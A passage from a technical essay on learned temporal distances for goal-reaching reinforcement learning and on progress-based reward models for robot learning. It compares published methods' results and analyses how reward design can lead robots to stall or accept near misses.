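maximise the average of d(s, g) over pairs of states

subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded move from s to s′

Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop when the shortest chain is taut, so the distance between them equals that chain's length.

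Suppose the recordings contain the moves A to B, B to C, A to D, D to E and E to C. The limit of 1 on each move, together with the triangle inequality, means d(A, C) can be at most 2 through B and at most 3 through D and E. Maximising the distances raises d(A, C) to the tighter limit, 2, which is the length of the shortest route, even if no recording contains a complete trip from A to C. The true shortest distances satisfy all the limits, so every pair of states can reach its own limit at the same time.

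If the search covers all quasimetrics and the data cover enough states and goals, the solution is exactly the shortest distance. With a flexible network and slightly loosened constraints, the error stays small even for states that are far apart. Both results assume that each move has only one possible outcome.

Wang and colleagues tested QRL on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. QRL learned from recordings of a driver that acted at random. It scored 86 on average over nine target states, on a scale where a planner that knows the full dynamics scores 100. The same objective with a symmetric distance scored 73, since such a distance can't reflect that gravity makes going up much harder than coming down. A planner that knew only the recorded moves scored 76, so QRL's network must have generalised to moves missing from the data.

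### When moves have uncertain outcomes

The average number of steps is an awkward distance when chance is involved. In the house where the floor gives way half the time, the average from the door to the treasure is infinite, because the agent may never arrive.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define a distance that avoids this problem. It uses M, the expected discounted visits that appeared in the formula for value. Under a given policy, the successor distance is

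d(s, g) = log M(g, g) − log M(s, g)

and Myers and colleagues take the policy that makes it smallest. Subtracting from log M(g, g) ensures that the distance from a state to itself is zero.

The formula becomes easier to read with T for the number of steps until the agent first arrives at g. Once there, it goes on to make the same visits as an agent that started at g, so M(s, g) is M(g, g) multiplied by the average of γᵀ. Therefore

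d(s, g) = −log(average of γᵀ)

where γᵀ counts as 0 if the agent never arrives. If the agent travels by way of w, the averages for the two legs multiply, so their distances add. The best policy for reaching g does at least as well as that, which gives the triangle inequality even when moves have random outcomes.

When every outcome is certain, the successor distance is the number of steps multiplied by the constant −log γ. At γ = 0.9 each step adds 0.105, so the treasure, two steps from the door, is at a distance of 0.21. The bad floor halves the average of γᵀ from 0.81 to 0.405, which raises the distance to 0.90, the same as for a safe passage of 8.6 steps. Bricking up the passage makes the distance infinite.

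A network can learn this distance from recordings, without any reward, through contrastive learning. In training, it is given a state and several candidate later states. One came a random number of steps later in the same run, and the others come from elsewhere in the data. The network learns to score the true pair highest. With enough data, the score becomes the logarithm of how much more likely g is after s than in general, up to a constant. The successor distance is then the score for g paired with itself minus the score for s paired with g.

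### The best route or the usual one?

The successor distance is defined for the best policy, but contrastive learning estimates it for whatever policy gathered the data, and the two values can differ greatly. A robot that starts at the closed end of a ten-step corridor and steps forwards and backwards at random takes 100 steps on average to get out. If the people in the house usually turn off into the kitchen, the estimated distance from the door to the treasure will be large even though the treasure is only two steps away, because the estimate depends on people's habits as well as the layout of the building.

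In the MountainCar test, a contrastive method without the triangle inequality scored 54 on the nine targets, and its learned values mostly resembled those of the random driver. The 54 is uncertain because the standard deviation across five training runs was 33. Building in the triangle inequality raised the score to 72, still short of QRL's 86. The triangle inequality helps because it lets the network join the first half of one run to the second half of another, but it can't remove detours within those halves.

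Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, try to get from the usual route to the best one. Their method, temporal metric distillation, starts from the contrastive estimate and keeps the triangle inequality. It then adds two conditions. One is that choosing an action takes no time, so the distance from a state s to "s with action a chosen" is zero. By the triangle inequality, the distance from s to the goal can then be no greater than the distance after any single action, including the best one. The other condition ties the distance to the dynamics:

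exp(−d(s with a chosen, g)) = γ × average of exp(−d(s′, g)) over the possible next states s′

This averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes instead of taking the luckiest one. Myers and colleagues prove that repeatedly imposing these conditions yields the distance under the best policy if the data cover every state and action.

It isn't clear that the best-policy distance always makes for better agents in practice. Methods that learn it step by step can accumulate errors over long trips, and Myers and colleagues note that methods based on the data policy often perform better. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) introduces a compromise called multistep quasimetric estimation. It keeps the same conditions but compares each state with both the next state and a waypoint several steps later in the same run, so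 information about distant goals spreads faster. However, the distance then partly reflects how the recorded agent got to the waypoint, so Zheng and colleagues prove only that the new policy is at least as good as the one that gathered the data. In a giant maze with a humanoid robot, the success rate fell from 26.5% to 0 when the method used only single steps.

### How well do agents navigate by these distances?

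*Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) returns to environments without chance and gives QRL more information about what a robot can do. QRL limits the distance only along recorded moves. The paper's method, ReQRL, also estimates from the data where the robot could get within a short period, such as 12 steps for a simulated ant. A car, for example, can't slide sideways, but it can end up further to one side by combining turns with driving forwards and backwards. ReQRL requires the robot's best movements over that period to shorten the distance by exactly the time they take. Another condition makes the learned distance less likely to fall in the direction of a wall.

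The table gives one result for each newer method, next to QRL's result on the same test. "Short runs" means the agent must reach distant goals after training only on data from short trips.

| Method | Test | Success rate | QRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor distance | Ant robot in a large maze, varied data | 74.5% | 51.5% |
| Temporal metric distillation | Ant robot in a maze with random teleporters | 49.6% | 2.3% |
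| Multistep quasimetric estimation | Ant robot in a giant maze, short runs | 35.1% | 0.4% |
| ReQRL | Humanoid robot in a large maze, short runs | 89% | 3% |

The newer method stands out on these tests, but less so on others. On a medium-sized maze, the successor distance beat QRL by only 78.0% to 76.5%. With a simple point robot among teleporters, temporal metric distillation reached 29.3% against QRL's 8.6%, but a method with no built-in triangle inequality reached 44.4%. In the giant ant maze with short runs, ReQRL succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 72% for a rival that plans over a graph of states.

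The success rates also depend on how each method turns a distance into a policy. Steccanella and colleagues removed most of this effect by using the same simple planner with every learned distance and letting it try out moves in the true simulator. With this planner, QRL's distance led to the goal 95% of the time in a giant point maze with short runs. QRL's complete learning system succeeded only 50% of the time in Zheng and colleagues' tests of that maze and 59% in Yamada and colleagues', so its distance was evidently better than those scores suggest.

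Zheng and colleagues also tried their method on a real robot arm, showing it a picture of the finished scene. The arm moved one object to the right place in 12 of 15 trials, two objects in 10 trials and four objects in 2. None of the three other methods managed all four.

Very distant goals are difficult for a further reason. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use the discounted version of steps-to-goal, in which a goal d steps away has the value

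V = −(1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, moving from 11 steps away to 10 raises this value by 0.90, while moving from 501 to 500 raises it by only 0.007. A small error in the network can therefore make a step toward the goal look like a step away from it. Ahn and colleagues found many such reversals along ideal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps. On many of the eight mazes they examined, an agent that used these values to pick its own intermediate targets succeeded less than 20% of the time. When given ideal targets instead, it succeeded about 90% of the time.

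One remedy is to count distance in blocks of several steps instead of single steps, so that the goal is fewer units away. When Yamada and colleagues compared the two approaches in the giant humanoid maze, counting in blocks raised the success rate from 18% to 95%.

### A lucky route can look short

Steccanella and colleagues define the minimum action distance as the smallest number of steps in which the agent has any chance of getting from one state to another. This is the ordinary shortest distance when outcomes are certain, but only a lower bound on how many steps the agent will take when they aren't.

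Suppose one route to a goal takes 2 steps but succeeds only one time in ten, and the agent never arrives if it fails. Another route takes 10 steps and always succeeds. The table compares them at γ = 0.95.

| | Risky route | Sure route |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum action distance | 2 | 10 |
| Average of γᵀ | 0.1 × 0.95² ≈ 0.09 | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 |
| Successor distance | 2.41 | 0.51 |
| Length of a sure route with the same successor distance | 47 steps | 10 steps |

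An agent that follows the minimum action distance takes the risky route and fails nine times in ten. QRL has the same weakness because its limits apply to every recorded move, including the lucky ones. If the data contain even one lucky trip, d can be no more than 2, however many failures they also contain. This probably explains much of QRL's trouble with the teleporters.

Ignoring probabilities can also be an advantage. If a robot's wheels slip slightly more often this week than last, the minimum action distance stays the same because the same moves are still possible. This distance also ranks routes correctly in a grid where every move fails equally often, but it misranks them when some routes are much riskier than others. Steccanella and colleagues leave open whether their approach could recover the average number of steps instead.

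The successor distance accounts for chance, but γ determines how much risk the agent will accept to save time. At γ = 0.95, the 2-step route is better if it works more than 66% of the time, and at γ = 0.99 it must work more than 92% of the time. The successor distance also differs from average travel time. If a failed attempt only puts the agent back at the start, the risky route takes 20 steps on average, but its successor distance equals that of a sure route of about 14 steps. Discounting gives early arrivals extra weight and makes very late ones nearly equivalent, so a route with variable travel times has a shorter successor distance than its average travel time would suggest.

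### Lucky outcomes relabelled as goals

Most attempts to reach a distant goal fail, at least early in training, and a failed attempt contains little information about how to reach that goal. Hindsight relabelling, which Yamada and colleagues credit to Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), makes these attempts more useful by treating a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal all along. If a robot aimed for the treasure but ended up in the kitchen, its path becomes a demonstration of how to get to the kitchen.

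When outcomes depend on chance, this can make luck look like skill. Suppose the data contain 1,000 attempts at the risky route, of which 100 succeed, and 100 trips along the sure route. After relabelling, 200 runs have the treasure as their goal, and half of them took the risky route. A learner that copies these runs will take the risky route half the time and reach the treasure in 55% of its attempts, though the sure route would get it there every time. A learner that estimates travel time from the same runs will do worse, because it will estimate 2 steps for the risky route and 10 for the sure one, and always take the risky route.

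The mistake is to look only at runs that ended at the goal. Of all the runs that started down each route, 100 of 1,000 reached the goal on one and all 100 did on the other. Contrastive learning uses this information because its scores depend on how often, as well as how quickly, a goal follows a given state and action. Temporal metric distillation also checks each move against goals taken from other runs, including goals that the move didn't lead to.

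Relabelling does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. If the 900 failures ended in a pit, the data now contain 900 successful demonstrations of how to reach the pit. These provide useful information about the building, but it would be a serious mistake to treat them as evidence that anyone wanted to be in the pit.

### A near goal and a better one

Suppose an agent can choose between two goals, and the run ends when it reaches either one. One is worth 6 and is 3 steps away, and the other is worth 10 and is 20 steps away. Both routes are certain. An agent that goes to the nearer goal chooses the one worth 6, and would still do so if the other were worth 1,000.

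Multiplying each goal's worth by γᵀ brings back the ordinary discounted value:

| γ | Near goal: 6γ³ | Far goal: 10γ²⁰ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.14 | 3.58 | Near |
| 0.98 | 5.65 | 6.68 | Far |
| 0.99 | 5.82 | 8.18 | Far |

The agent chooses the far goal if 10γ²⁰ > 6γ³, which means γ¹⁷ > 0.6, or γ above about 0.970. So the discount factor can make the agent choose the nearer goal even when the reward model rates both correctly.

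The discount factor γ sets how much delay matters, although designers often choose it for technical reasons. Zheng and colleagues list it among their network settings, at 0.995 for the simulated tasks and 0.98 for the robot arm. At 0.98, an outcome 34 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one. The arm takes five actions a second, so a tidy table loses half its value with about every seven seconds of delay. Hardly anyone is that impatient. This does no harm when there is only one goal and the agent still finds a good route to it, but it would matter if the arm had to choose between a quick job and a better one that took longer.

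The near goal is sometimes the right choice. If both goals reappear and the agent starts again from the same place after each trip, the near goal yields a reward of 2 per step and the far one 0.5, and no discount factor favours the far one. A designer has to know both what the goals are worth and how the environment works to tell which case applies.

Distance can also leave out what happens on the way. In CliffWalking, a standard test environment, an agent that falls off the cliff lands back at the start. Steccanella and colleagues point out that this makes falling a shortcut to the start, and the minimum action distance treats it as such. Wang and colleagues' definition allows different weights for different moves, so a designer could give the fall a large one. But someone who objects to falling would have to supply that weight, because step counts don't include it.

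### Who chooses the goal?

Researchers who work on these methods can fairly reply that they never meant the distance to choose goals. In all the goal-reaching tests above, someone else supplies the goal, as a position in a maze or a picture of a finished scene, and the distance only helps the agent reach it. Such a distance ought to depend on the dynamics, and using it doesn't confuse what is reachable with what is wanted as long as the goal is kept separate.

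Yamada and colleagues measure the distance to a goal only by the robot's position on the floor, so its posture on arrival doesn't matter. That choice required human judgement, because data about how robots move can't show whether posture should matter.

The reply no longer holds when someone uses the distance to choose among goals, or as a reward with no goal attached, as can happen when robots learn a reward from the time elapsed in demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues add a temporal distance to the reward to encourage exploration. At each step, the agent earns a bonus equal to the distance from the closest state it has already visited in that episode to its new state. In the hardest of their maze games, this agent came close to the best possible score within 20 million steps, about twice as fast as the best competing method. The bonus favors places that are hard to reach over easy ones.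 But it isn't potential-based, so it may change which policy is best, and the agent still needs the game's own reward for a reason to finish.

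## What happens when robots are rewarded for progress?

In a video of someone folding a towel, the towel is usually closer to folded at the end than in the middle. Progress-reward methods use this pattern to label training data. The simplest method labels frame t of a successful T-frame demonstration with a progress of t/T, so frame 100 of 400 is labelled 25% done. A neural network learns to predict these labels from the images and a description of the task, and its predictions serve as rewards while a robot practises.

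Predicted progress resembles a value more than a reward, because it is high wherever success is close. It also depends on how the demonstrator worked, since a pause or a fumble raises the progress label as much as a good move does.

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2021 that already used elapsed time as a stand-in for closeness to the goal. In VIP (2022), Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues trained a network to turn pictures into points, so that the distance between the current picture and a goal picture reflects how reachable the goal is. Later systems use vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, so one reward model can cover many tasks. GVL (2024) gives an existing model the frames of a video in shuffled order and has it estimate how far along the task is in each one. VLAC (2025) compares two pictures and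 predicts how much progress the robot made or lost between them.

### What order-correlation scores test

Developers often check a progress model with value-order correlation, or VOC. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) calculates it as the correlation between each frame's predicted progress and its time in a successful video. A score of 1 means predictions rise in perfect step with time.

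Value-order correlation (VOC) doesn't distinguish progress from elapsed time because it uses time as the right answer. A model that only tracked elapsed time would score 1. A model whose predictions rose steadily from 0 to only 0.01 would also score 1, because correlation ignores scale. A model that correctly lowered its estimate when the demonstrator dropped something would score less than 1.

We can tell them apart using failed attempts, since time passes in those too. Liang and colleagues trained three versions of their reward model, Robometer, and tested each on robots and scenes it had not seen before. The ranking score in the table is the share of pairs of attempts that the model orders correctly, minus the share it orders incorrectly.

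| Training | VOC | Ranking score | Average gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Time labels and comparisons of runs | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed runs included | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The VOC scores are almost identical, but with time labels alone, a failed attempt ends with nearly as much predicted progress as a successful one. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a general vision-language model on another set of videos. On those videos, it scored 0.73 on VOC, compared with 0.65 for Robometer without fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model's gap between successes and failures was only 0.008, compared with 0.141 for Robometer.

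### Robo-Dopamine

Tan and colleagues released Robo-Dopamine in December 2025. Its progress labels improve on those based on elapsed time alone. People mark the frames that divide each demonstration into subtasks, and the system samples the same number of points from each subtask. In a task with four subtasks, completing each one therefore adds 25% to the progress label, whether it took two seconds or twenty. Within a subtask, the label still rises steadily with time.

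The model learns from pairs of moments to predict the progress between them. It measures a step forward as a share of the progress remaining and a step back as a share of the progress already made, so going from 0.6 to 0.8 is +50% and falling from 0.8 to 0.6 is −25%. This keeps total progress between 0 and 1 however many steps the system adds up. To limit drift, the system averages three estimates: one that builds on the previous moment, one measured from the start and one measured back from the goal. Tan and colleagues trained the model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people, and adapted it to each new task with a single demonstration.

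With Φ for predicted progress, the robot's reward for a step from s to s′ is

completion reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the completion reward is 1 if Φ(s′) is at least 0.95 and 0 otherwise. The rest is potential-based shaping.

On three real tasks, robots trained with the full system succeeded 85.0% of the time. Without the policy-invariant shaping, success fell to 41.3%, and Tan and colleagues report that the robots reached "good-enough" states and stagnated there. No other change reduced success as much. It was 62.5% to 70.0% with only one of the three progress estimates, and 63.2% without the adaptation to the new task.

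The ablation is strong evidence that the form of a progress bonus matters on physical robots. The reason is less clear, because Tan and colleagues don't say what replaced the shaping or whether they kept the completion reward. The replacement was probably the plain difference in progress, which they criticise elsewhere in the paper and which slightly favours time spent at high progress.

The robot with the plug shows how much the completion reward matters. It holds the plug at progress 0.9, and a failed try sends it back to 0 for 20 steps. Tan and colleagues used γ = 0.98 on their real robots. At that discount factor, with the plain difference as the only reward, trying beats holding still only if more than 75% of tries succeed. A completion reward of 1 lowers this threshold to 21%, and the correct shaping removes it. The real robots started with success rates near zero, so even 21% may be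 too high at first. A robot could therefore learn early on to hold still, and then practice too little to discover that trying had become worthwhile.

### A completion signal made from progress

The shaping theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best for the completion reward. But Robo-Dopamine gives that reward when predicted progress reaches 0.95, so the guarantee applies to the best policy for reaching that prediction, which may differ from the best policy for completing the task.

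Suppose a reward model scores a plug resting crookedly against its socket as 96% progress. The robot can then earn the full completion reward by leaving the plug there, and shaping preserves that policy just as it would a good one. The reward model for the Private Eye agent that almost caught the suspect had the same kind of error.

Even a model that predicts its labels perfectly can signal completion too early. In a task with four subtasks, progress reaches 0.95 four-fifths of the way through the last one. Signaling completion then may be harmless if the demonstrator spent the remaining time letting go of a finished object, but not if they spent it pushing a plug into its socket.

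Liang and colleagues saw the problem with RoboReward, another progress model. They used its scores both as rewards and to detect success. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The attempt then ended early, and training reinforced the mistake.

Tan and colleagues' model correctly sorted 167 of 180 recorded attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, using a somewhat different rule for completion. This is some reassurance, but recorded attempts are an easier test than training, because a robot in training will return to any mistake that earns it a reward. They recognise this risk and propose an optional check. In unfamiliar scenes, the estimate from the start and the estimate from the goal tend to disagree, and the system then largely ignores the new reading. The check wouldn't catch a near miss that both estimates rate highly.

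Their proof also assumes that attempts never end, so a time limit can again favour a good-enough state unless the final potential is set to 0. An independent completion signal, such as a person's judgement or a sensor in the socket, would remove the larger problem, because errors in the progress model would no longer change what counts as success.

### How much does a failed fold earn?

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared progress models on a successful and a failed attempt to fold cloth. Each model added 1 to a running total whenever its progress estimate rose above its previous maximum. The table shows the failed attempt's total as a fraction of the successful one's.

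| Model | Failed attempt's total ÷ successful attempt's total |
|---|---|
| RARM | 0.50 |
| VIP | 0.82 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.84 |
| Robometer | 0.88 |
| GVL | 0.97 |
| RARM without its confidence check | 1.89 |

RARM compares short clips of the robot's attempt with clips from one successful demonstration. It uses the best match to estimate the robot's progress, but raises the estimate only if the match is good enough. Without this check, a failed attempt earned almost twice as much reward as a successful one.

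The comparison appears to rest on a single pair of attempts, and the counting rule comes from RARM. Under that rule the total can only rise, so it ignores any fall in predicted progress, whereas Robo-Dopamine's own reward subtracts lost progress. The 0.84 therefore doesn't measure what a robot trained with Robo-Dopamine would have earned. A score of 0 isn't necessarily right either, because an attempt that fails halfway has still made some progress.

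RARM's rule doesn't penalize failed tries, so the robot has no reason to protect a high score by holding still. But the rule also doesn't penalize dropping the cloth, and it doesn't reward recovery until the robot passes its previous best. Since each new maximum earns a reward of 1 whatever its size, a robot that moves slowly through every stage of the demonstration gets more reward than one that finds a shortcut. The rule isn't potential-based, and it isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

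### Learning from failures, stalls and reversals

Time labels are wrong for a failed attempt because they would mark its last frame as 100% complete. Robometer avoids this problem by comparing whole runs. Its training data contain more than a million runs from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. The model learns to rank a success above a failure at the same task, the right task above the wrong one, and a video played forwards above one that partly rewinds. For the rewound videos, it also trains on progress labels that fall.

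In a test on a real robot, training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement.

However, comparing whole runs doesn't show when things went wrong. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds comparisons between moments in the same run. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, progress is clearly lower just after the drop than before it or after the recovery, even if it is hard to say whether the drop left the task 20% or 30% complete. Annotators mark such events, and training penalises the model whenever its predictions break this order. Time labels from successful runs still set the progress scale.

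Nie and colleagues tested these ingredients on four simulated tasks, starting each version from the same model. The success rate, averaged over robot training, was 19.6% with time labels alone, 19.4% with added comparisons of whole runs, and 36.7% with added comparisons of moments. A version trained on the same extra runs, but not on the marked events, reached 19.1%, so the extra data alone didn't produce the gain.

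Dropping the time labels didn't work either. Without them, the model's predictions matched the marked order more often than any other version's, but they varied by only 0.002 within a run, too little to guide a robot. In runs where the robot lost progress and never recovered it, even the best version's predictions matched the marked order only 54% of the time, up from 42% with time labels alone.

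*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead constructs a progress curve that can fall. Annotators mark where each subtask ends and where the robot works badly or undoes its work, and a fixed rule turns these marks into numbers. For example, a robot that has completed six of the nine subtasks in building a model aeroplane, and is halfway through inserting a screw, is at 6.5/9. If it drops the screw, progress falls only to 6/9, because the wing it attached earlier is still in place. The rule relies on an assumption about the dynamics, that later failures never undo earlier subtasks, which would be wrong if the falling screw knocked the wing off.

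On 50 unfamiliar tasks, Grana's typical error was 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.227 for Robometer, the best alternative. Both errors were measured against curves built by Grana's own rule. When Cao and colleagues used Grana's predictions to train robots from recorded attempts, the robots succeeded in 65% of trials on one task and 67% on another, compared with 50% and 42% for the best competing rewards. Each method had 20 trials on the first task and 12 on the second, so the difference on each task was three successes.

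For this training, Cao and colleagues rewarded the difference in progress without the γ. Their labels capture setbacks better than Robo-Dopamine's, but the reward built from them has the flaw that Tan and colleagues warned about. Cao and colleagues' learning method keeps the robot close to its recorded behaviour, which probably limited the harm. Nie and colleagues use the correct shaping formula, set the potential to 0 when an attempt ends, and add the progress bonus to the task's own reward. Their robots therefore cannot gain from the bonus by stopping early.

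### Do progress rewards help?

Progress rewards often help a great deal, mainly by reducing the practice a robot needs. With Robo-Dopamine, real robots needed 150 attempts to reach 80% of their final success rate, compared with 183 for robots given only a completion reward. These figures understate the saving, because the Robo-Dopamine robots' final success rate was much higher. In one run of each method, Nie and colleagues' robot took 15 minutes to plug in a connector ten times in a row, while a robot given only a completion reward took about 45 minutes.

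*Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain for plain time labels in simulation. The table lists this result with other comparisons of a progress reward and a completion reward.

| Progress reward | Test | Success, completion reward only | Success with progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | Eight real tasks | 68% | 95% |
| Robo-Dopamine | Ten simulated tasks | 80% | 81% |
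| Event2Reward | Three real insertion tasks, 30 minutes | 23% | 60% |
| Event2Reward | Three other real tasks, 30 minutes | 67% | 90% |
| RARM | Folding clothes, 90 attempts | 23% | 83% |
| Plain time labels | Simulated object handling | 54% | 61% |
| Robometer, as tested by Nie and colleagues | Ten simulated tasks with varied goals | 66% | 56% |
| Robometer, as tested by Yang and colleagues | Passing an object between two arms, 90 attempts | 47% | 17% |

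In the first five rows, researchers report on their own method. In the last two, they compare their own method with Robometer, so they had less reason to get good results from Robometer. Still, these two rows show that a robot can do worse with a progress reward than without one. In the hand-over task, the robot did worse with Robometer's reward than with the completion reward after 30, 60 and 90 training attempts.

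Progress rewards help most when robots rarely succeed by chance. Before any practice, the robot folded the clothes in 2 of 30 trials. Practice with a completion reward raised that to only 7, while practice with RARM, which gives credit for partial folds, raised it to 25. On simpler tasks, a completion reward may be enough if the robot trains for longer. Liang and colleagues chose two simulated tasks that robots with a completion reward eventually learned almost perfectly, and on these the progress reward sped up learning but did not change the final result much.

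### Predicting the steps that remain

Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6, a robot control model from November 2025, estimates how many steps remain until success and treats the estimate as a value. The underlying reward is −1 for each step until the robot succeeds, with a large penalty for failure. Training then favours actions with a high advantage.

Penalizing the robot for each step it uses removes the incentive to stall. If 40 steps remain and the robot waits for one, it has used a step and still has 40 to go, so waiting has an advantage of −1. A useful step leaves 39 and has an advantage of 0. A fumble that adds 30 steps to the remaining 40 has an advantage of −31.

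The method still needs a reliable judgement of success, because it favours the quickest result judged successful. The size of the failure penalty also matters. If a hasty grasp saves 50 steps but adds 5 percentage points to the chance of failure, a robot maximising reward should use it whenever the penalty is below 1,000 steps. The penalty should reflect how much people mind a failure, which can't be worked out from step counts.

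The estimates can also be wrong when demonstrators hesitate or overshoot. Wang and colleagues compared several progress models on four real tasks by using each one to choose which recorded actions a robot should imitate most. Plain time labels did worse than ordinary imitation on all four tasks, with both clumsy and expert demonstrations. They also tested their own version of the estimates behind π\*0.6. On the hardest task, inserting a charger, those estimates raised success from 10% to 30% with clumsy demonstrations but lowered it from 47% to 37% with expert ones. Because Wang and colleagues used a different training procedure from π\*0.6, their results test only the estimates.

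A further test suggests that the estimates are less reliable for small errors. They put 98% of pairs from clearly different stages of a task in the right order, but only 68% of pairs that differed by a small misalignment, where guessing would get 50%. Wang and colleagues' method, PRIME, got 92.5% of the misalignment pairs right. It links similar moments from different demonstrations and finds the shortest route through them to success, measured by how far the robot's hand moves instead of how long it takes. This reveals a detour in one demonstration when another contains a shorter route. With PRIME, the robot succeeded at inserting the charger 50% of the time with clumsy demonstrations and 67% with expert ones.

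## Should a reward model's internal features know the dynamics?

A progress model gives a higher score the closer a robot is to success. A reward model can also use knowledge of the dynamics without rewarding closeness. A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a score from them. Engineers can train the features to predict what happens next while training the score only on what people want.

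The brick-wall test applies to the reward model's score, not its features. If someone bricks up the passage to the treasure, features that predict the next state should change, but the reward for the treasure should not. Conversely, a network whose features don't represent walls can still reward standing at the door if people preferred clips that ended there.

### Learning from moves that nobody has labelled

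Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called REED to reduce the number of comparisons people have to make. Reward networks usually learn only from labelled clips, which are a small part of what an agent does. REED also trains the network on every move the agent has made, because a recorded move shows what it led to without any label. For each move, the network does the following:

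1. It turns the state and the action into separate lists of numbers, then combines them into features for the pair.
2. A simple layer uses these features to predict the list of numbers for the next state.
3. The network computes the actual list for the next state, and training brings the prediction closer to it. In the "distillation" version, the two only have to match. In the "contrastive" version, the prediction must also pick out the true next state from a batch of others.

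A final layer turns the features of the pair into a reward, which the network fits to comparisons using the usual formula. The list for the next state leaves out the agent's next action so that the reward doesn't depend on the policy. The features therefore describe the effects of single moves, while value also depends on what the agent does afterwards.

The two kinds of training alternate. In a task where a two-legged figure learns to walk, the agent practises for 20,000 steps, and the network then trains to predict all the recorded moves. REED keeps three copies of the network and selects for labelling the pairs of clips on which they disagree most. After the reward is fitted to these labels, the agent practises again.

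Metcalf and colleagues had three hypotheses about why this should help. They thought a model must relate states, actions and next states to learn preferences about the effects of actions. They expected knowledge of the dynamics to help the reward generalise between actions with similar outcomes, and they expected rewards to be more stable during training if the network had learned from all the agent's moves.

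### How many labels did REED save?

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) gives fuller results for three simulated walking and running tasks and several robot-arm tasks. The table shows agents' performance over the course of training as a share of that of an agent trained on the true reward. Each range covers the two versions of REED.

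| Task | Usual method, 50 labels | REED, 50 labels | Usual method, 500 labels | REED, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.21 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.74 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.38 | 0.65–0.83 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Running cheetah | 0.35 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.86 | 0.88–0.94 |

(For the four-legged walker with 50 labels, the later paper's main table gives 0.31 for the contrastive version, but its full results and the earlier paper both give 0.83.)

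Metcalf and colleagues' claim that REED does as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500 holds only for the four-legged walker. Their results for other amounts of feedback suggest that 50 labels with REED are equivalent to 250 to 500 without it for the two-legged walker, and 100 to 200 for the cheetah. The benefit also depends on how the agent learns. With another standard training algorithm, REED clearly helped the four-legged walker but made little difference to the other two at 50 labels.

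A computer supplied all these labels by adding up the true rewards in each clip, sometimes with deliberate errors. The labels never accounted for what would happen after a clip, so the experiments can't show how REED performs when labels reflect human expectations about the future. If people judge by bootstrapped return, features that help predict the future might make it easier for the network to learn value instead of reward.

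### Which hypothesis do the ablations support?

REED changes the design of the network as well as its training, since it processes states and actions separately before combining them. Metcalf and colleagues tested the new design without the prediction training:

| Task and number of labels | Usual network | New design only | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
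| Four-legged walker, 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| Pressing a button, 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Pressing a button, 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole, 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole, 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

They conclude that the new design doesn't matter. That fits the walking tasks, where nearly all the gain comes from the prediction training. But on the robot-arm tasks, the new design alone often did as well as REED or better. Results varied a lot between runs, so it is uncertain which of the two is better. Still, the arm results are poor evidence that knowledge of the dynamics helped.

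In another test, the network learned to match each image with an altered copy. Like REED, this task used the agent's unlabelled experience, but it contained no information about what actions do. On the two-legged walker, averaged over different numbers of labels, the score was 0.09 for the usual method, 0.20 with image matching and 0.43 to 0.46 with REED. On the four-legged walker, the scores were 0.29, 0.50 and 0.64 to 0.66. Training on more of the agent's experience therefore explains part of the gain, and learning the dynamics seems to add more.

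The results best support the hypothesis about generalisation, though only indirectly. REED helped most when labels were scarce, which is when a network has to generalise furthest, but Metcalf and colleagues didn't directly test whether REED gives similar rewards to actions with similar outcomes. They did find that REED's rewards were more stable between updates when there were few labels, but with 500 or more there was little difference. Knowledge of the dynamics is evidently not essential for learning preferences, because with 1,000 labels the usual method reached 0.85 on the two-legged walker, close to REED's 0.90.

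### Storing the future separately from what is wanted

REED's features support a reward, and the agent still has to learn from that reward how to act. Successor features also store what the agent will encounter later, so that it can work out values directly. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing the reward for a step as

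r = φ · w

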